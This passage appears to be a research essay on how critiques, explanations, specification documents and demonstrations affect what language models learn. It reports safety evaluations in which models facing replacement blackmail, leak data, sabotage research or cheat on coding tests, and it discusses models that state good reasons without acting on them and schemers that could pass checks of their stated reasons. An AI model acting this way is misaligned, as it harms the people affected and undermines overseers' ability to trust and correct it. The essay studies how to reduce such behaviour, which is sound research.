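The calculation also assumes an observer who understands the comment, and the CoinRun agent doesn't understand language. A language model may understand the comment while reading it, but how training uses the comment determines whether the model behaves differently later, when it no longer has the comment to read.

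### What a model learns from a critique

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, uses a language model as its own teacher. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. The trainer collects feedback on each answer, such as an error message, a failed test or a written evaluation. A successful answer can also serve as feedback on a failed one.
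3. The same model reads the question and the feedback, then recalculates how probable each token of its original answer was. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without the feedback towards the recalculated ones.

For each token the model could have written at a given point, the training signal is

log [P(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / P(token | question, answer so far)].

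The signal is positive if the feedback makes a token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if the probability stays the same. In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its answer with this feedback, it lowers the probability mainly of the tokens that extend the range to n. If the probability of one of these tokens fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the signal would be log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

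The feedback therefore affects training only through the choices the model faced while writing that answer. Any effect on other questions depends on how the parameter changes generalize.

Suppose a language model plays CoinRun by writing out its moves, all of them to the right, and the trainer comments that it was correct to go for the coin. The comment doesn't suggest that any move was wrong, so the recalculated probabilities would be almost the same and the update would be close to zero. A reader could learn the trainer's goal from the comment, but this method would teach the model almost none of this. If the model had written down its reasoning before moving, the comment might raise the probability of "I should get the coin" and lower that of "I should reach the wall". This could change its behaviour in other levels, if its moves depend on what it writes.

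Hübotter and colleagues mostly used feedback about what had gone wrong, not about the reasons behind a goal. On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning from scores alone. When they averaged the token signals into one number per answer, SDPO still did better than training on scores, though separate signals for each token worked better still. The content of the feedback therefore helped even without denser signals.

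However, these tests used the same programming problems as the training, with half of each problem's test cases held back. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on half of the problems and tested them on the other half. SDPO lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 percentage points, while training on scores raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points.

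The results were similar in science. Training a model on chemistry questions with SDPO raised its accuracy in chemistry from 41.3% to 77.7%, while training on scores raised it to 68.9%. But SDPO lowered the model's average accuracy in four other areas by 16.6 points, whereas training on scores raised it by 1.6 points. This shows that a model can learn a great deal from dense feedback on its own attempts without learning much that carries over to other problems. The tests measure skill, though, so they don't show which goals the models learned.

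Part of the difficulty may be that feedback doesn't always make the model a good judge of its own answers. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites a study in which the recalculated probabilities were hardly better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, though they worked better in biology. The kind of feedback matters too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, concludes that the final answer is the easiest thing to show the teacher but the least useful, and that feedback at an intermediate level of abstraction seems to work best. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that general advice worked better than a full critique for a small model.

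A trainer can also teach the model to write the critique. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this with several other ways of using critiques from a larger model. They measured the trained model's accuracy on its first attempt, without a critique. The table shows the results for logic puzzles about who is lying and for a standard set of mathematics problems.

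| Training | Logic puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| Scores only | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| Scores, with a chance to read a critique and try again | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| Learning to give the revised answer on the first attempt | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Learning to predict the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% |

Giving the model critiques to read during training made almost no difference to its first attempts on these two tasks. The critiques helped when the model was trained to produce them or the answers they led to. In a further test of the revised-answer method, critiques worked better than only telling the model whether its previous answer was correct.

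Unlike SDPO, learning to predict a critique trains the model on the critique's own words, which matters for the goals it learns. If the critique is "you were right to go for the coin", the model is updated on those words even when every move was correct, so it has to learn something about when the trainer would mention coins. Song and colleagues measured only whether answers improved, but an earlier experiment tested whether predicting explanations can change which goal an agent learns.

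### Explanations that name one feature

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. During training in one experiment, the correct object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by following any one of these features. In the tests, one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it followed.

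Some of the agents also had to predict short explanations, which a program generated during training. For each of these agents, the explanations mentioned only one of three features. The explanations didn't affect the reward, and the agents didn't need them in the tests. Agents trained without explanations tended to rely on colour, the simplest feature, while those trained with them followed the named feature more than 85% of the time, whichever it was.

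This is the clearest evidence that the content of feedback can determine which rule an agent learns when the rewards fit several rules equally well. The explanations worked without adding any situation in which the three rules would earn different rewards. Identifying one of three equally likely features takes only log₂3 bits of information (about 1.6), but the agents needed many repetitions of the explanations to learn from them.

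The relevance of the information mattered much more than the amount. In the basic version of the task, only one feature distinguished the correct object in each episode, and that feature varied between episodes. Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents to reconstruct the images they saw, which supplies far more information than a short explanation. These agents still didn't learn the task properly, while agents that predicted explanations did, whether or not they also reconstructed images. This comparison measured success at the task, not which of several equally successful rules the agents learned.

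Explanations helped less when they didn't depend on what the agent had just done, and irrelevant ones didn't help at all. Giving agents the explanations as an input, instead of training agents to predict them, didn't help either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily ignore an input than something it has to predict.

The explanations probably worked as labels that led the network to represent one feature more clearly, which made that feature easier to use when choosing an object. They can't have persuaded the agents of anything, because the agents knew no language beforehand. Colours, shapes and textures also appeared in different combinations from one episode to the next, which helped the agents work out which words went with which features. If the coin in CoinRun always appeared beside the same wall, an agent learning language from scratch might take "coin" to mean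 the wall, because the words would be as ambiguous as the rewards.

The experiment had only three runs for each kind of explanation, and its objects and sentences were very simple. Unlike these agents, pretrained language models have already learned what coins are, so developers can give them reasons that refer to things far outside the training examples.

### Documents and demonstrations that give reasons

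Some AI companies write a specification, a document that describes how they want their models to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on many computer-generated documents that discussed such a specification and the reasons behind it. This training comes after pretraining and before the model learns from examples of good behaviour.

The first test used preferences about cheese. Two copies of a model read documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a general preference for affordable things, and the second copy's to support for American culture. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while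 the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, so the documents determined how the models generalized. But the documents discussed the general values explicitly, so the models had learned about those values before training on the cheese conversations. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the same values less strongly.

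Li and colleagues then used the method to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In their tests, a model handling a company's email discovered that the company might replace it, and could respond by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The examples of good behaviour were short conversations that involved no such work.

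| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

At this scale, neither documents nor examples alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. With up to 80,000 examples, however, training Qwen3-32B on examples with written reasoning also brought harmful actions close to zero. The documents may therefore have reduced the number of examples the model needed, rather than teaching it something it couldn't learn from examples.

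Adding more rules is a simpler way to improve a specification than explaining the reasons behind them. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five basic rules. One contained only those rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one divided the five rules into many detailed ones. Both longer versions reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing a model from twisting its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, explanations reduced this failure from 20% to 2%, while extra rules reduced it to 12%.

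In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how much the reasons given in training examples matter. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented examples in which an AI assistant could achieve its goal by doing something unethical but declined. They then tested the model in similar situations in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

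| Training examples | Approximate amount | Misaligned behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant declines the unethical action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The assistant declines and discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

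The second and third rows both show correct behaviour in the same kinds of situation, but the examples with reasons had a much larger effect. The advice examples are more interesting because they were much less like the tests, with the user facing the dilemma and the assistant only giving advice. This training also did better than the larger sets on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

The reasons weren't the only difference between the good and bad training sets. To make the advice examples, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's specification more closely. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Rewriting may have improved the advice's tone, judgment and completeness as well as its explanations. The experiment is good evidence that correct actions alone are not enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

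A smaller experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, shows why a careful control matters. They trained a model to box its final answers to mathematics questions, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of these answers when trained on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training answer began with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}".

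De la Fuente and Conmy then replaced this sentence with one that had nothing to do with boxes: "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. Other irrelevant sentences led to rates between 21.5% and 62.5%. They can't explain this result. The stated rule worked best, but much of its apparent effect may have come from adding any sentence at all. A test of longer ethical explanations would need a similar control, with text of the same length and quality but no relevant reasons.

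### How far the effect of documents extends

The contrary evidence comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that chose to behave well. The documents included the systems' reasons for rejecting the alternative. A second copy trained on documents about AI systems that chose to behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

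On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the copy that had read about good behaviour did best and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst, as expected. On a wider set of conversations, the first two copies did about equally well, and both usually did at least as well as the third. In tests where the copies used tools or worked on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average results didn't differ significantly. The later reasoning training affected behaviour in these broader tests more than the documents did.

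This is a serious problem for the idea that reading about good reasons is enough to produce good behaviour everywhere. It less clearly contradicts Li and colleagues, who followed their documents with examples of the behaviour they wanted and found that documents alone did much less. Their documents were also about the model's own specification, while OpenAI's were about fictional systems. The amount of text is a less likely explanation for the different results, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Li and colleagues used 41 million, though OpenAI suggests its set might still have been too small.

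Kutasov and colleagues found more lasting effects. Documents about Anthropic's specification, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the improvements from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only reasoning. The two companies also used different models and documents, so their results don't show which difference mattered.

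A team at Google DeepMind tried to reproduce the benefits of both documents and examples with Gemini 3 Flash. They listed good traits, generated documents about a world in which Gemini had those traits, then trained the model on conversations that demonstrated them. The tests differed from the training conversations in several ways. In one test, the model acted as a therapist while another model, playing a deluded client, tried over many messages to get it to agree. In others, the model used tools while being pressured to break rules.

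Training on conversations improved results in all four safety tests. Training on the documents helped in most of them, often adding to the gains from the conversations, but the team spent many weeks getting it to work without damaging the model's abilities. These results support the general approach on a second company's model.

The Gemini team also had a clear case of underspecification. To teach the model good judgment about when to act, they generated examples of it asking users to clarify vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Gopher had made much the same mistake with 6 + 2. The Gemini team had a written description of the trait they wanted, but their examples were still consistent with the simpler habit of always asking.

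Later training can also undo the benefits. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated examples could erase the reductions in agentic misalignment while leaving the model's other abilities intact. The improvements lasted better when the model first read documents about the specification, or when its training mixed in ordinary answers it had written itself.

### Feedback on the model's own attempts

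Feedback in the strict sense responds to what the model did, so it can address mistakes that the developers didn't expect. These documents and demonstrations aren't feedback in that sense, because a document presents the same reasons whatever the model would have done, and a demonstration shows an answer that someone else chose. The experiments with them show that reasons can affect generalization, but not that a critique containing the same reasons would affect it too. SDPO, for example, could leave a model almost unchanged if the model had behaved correctly for the wrong reason.

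Training on scores of the model's own attempts can also generalize widely. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The researchers generated realistic conversations in areas such as health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for judging the answers. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them.

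The model trained on these traits did better in 44 of 53 tests that others had developed separately, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant in 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse in three. Jagadeesh and colleagues note in a summary of the study that they hadn't first trained the model on documents describing the traits.

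In a stricter test, they rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, without explaining how health related to other subjects. The resulting model improved in 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. For example, on coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

The results depended on what the scores measured. Rewarding the beneficial traits produced significant improvements in seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly in any of the ten.

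One possible explanation is that pretraining had already linked honesty about medicine with honesty about code, as parts of the same kind of character. A score could then strengthen the whole character, even without a written reason. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the general tendency here was good.

More frequent refusals don't fully explain the improvement. The trained model refused more often in the alignment tests (23.9% versus 13.2%), but it still scored higher in 19 of 20 tests on the questions that both models answered. It also improved in 14 of 16 tests based on real users' conversations, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to behave well in obvious tests.

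These results weaken the case that a system needs feedback with reasons to generalize well. But they don't cover the case where a reason should help most, when the training conversations fit two goals that pretraining has linked equally strongly with good behaviour. A direct test would give two models equally long critiques of their own answers, include reasons that distinguish the two goals in only one model's critiques, and then compare the models in situations where the goals conflict. Lampinen and colleagues came close to this test with their simple agents.

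### Stated reasons and the reasons behind behaviour

Training on written reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what determines its actions, so a model that has learned to give the right reason may not act on it. If a CoinRun agent learned to print "I am going for the coin" while it ran right, the statement would be true in every training level, and a trainer would have no reason to correct it.

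The Gemini team found that its early document-trained models could list the traits they were supposed to have but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Documents were much more effective than example conversations at teaching models to state the traits, but the conversations changed behaviour more reliably.

Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection in their own models, where those that remembered more of Anthropic's specification also tended to answer open-ended questions better and blackmail less often. This suggests that the models had done more than memorize the text. But many of the models that remembered more had also trained on more documents, which could have improved their behaviour in other ways. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic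 released.

The order of training might affect whether a model adopts reasons or merely repeats them. In a comment on *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader argued that a model should learn its specification before it has any idea of itself, because it could then most easily conclude that the specification describes it. A model that already had an identity might instead conclude that its developers wanted to see certain traits and that it should play along. Li and colleagues replied that they normally train the model on the documents before it learns to act as an assistant. For the agentic misalignment tests, however, they started from models that had already learned this. Those models still improved greatly, but nobody compared the two orders directly.

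Stating a reason can also make a model act on it. De la Fuente and Conmy found that starting the model's answer with the sentence about boxes made it more likely to box its answer. A language model tends to stay consistent with what it has just written, so a reason written before an action can influence that action. The effect might disappear when the model acts without writing its reasoning first. But the effect didn't depend on the sentence always coming first in training, since the model still boxed most answers after training with the sentence at different points.

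Researchers have also tried to train the connection between explanations and behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the principles it states match how it responds to requests. The match improved even for principles left out of training. A match alone isn't enough for safety, because a model can achieve it by accurately describing bad behaviour, though such descriptions would still help developers notice the problem.

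*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested whether such explanations stay accurate when behaviour changes. The researchers trained a model to explain how hints affected its answers to multiple-choice questions, while also teaching it new answers to nonsense questions it could not have had opinions about before. The examples of explanations stayed the same, but the model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than the original model's behaviour. This is encouraging evidence that a model can report on itself instead of repeating a fixed script, at least for a simple influence that researchers can check.

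Checking a stated reason requires changing whether it applies. Suppose a model declines to blackmail an engineer and explains that this would violate his privacy. Researchers could change the scenario so that the information is already public, or so that the model could threaten him without using private information. If the model declines only when blackmail would violate his privacy, that reason probably plays some part in its choices. A schemer that understood the test could give admirable reasons and always make choices that match them, so the method works best on systems that aren't trying to pass it.
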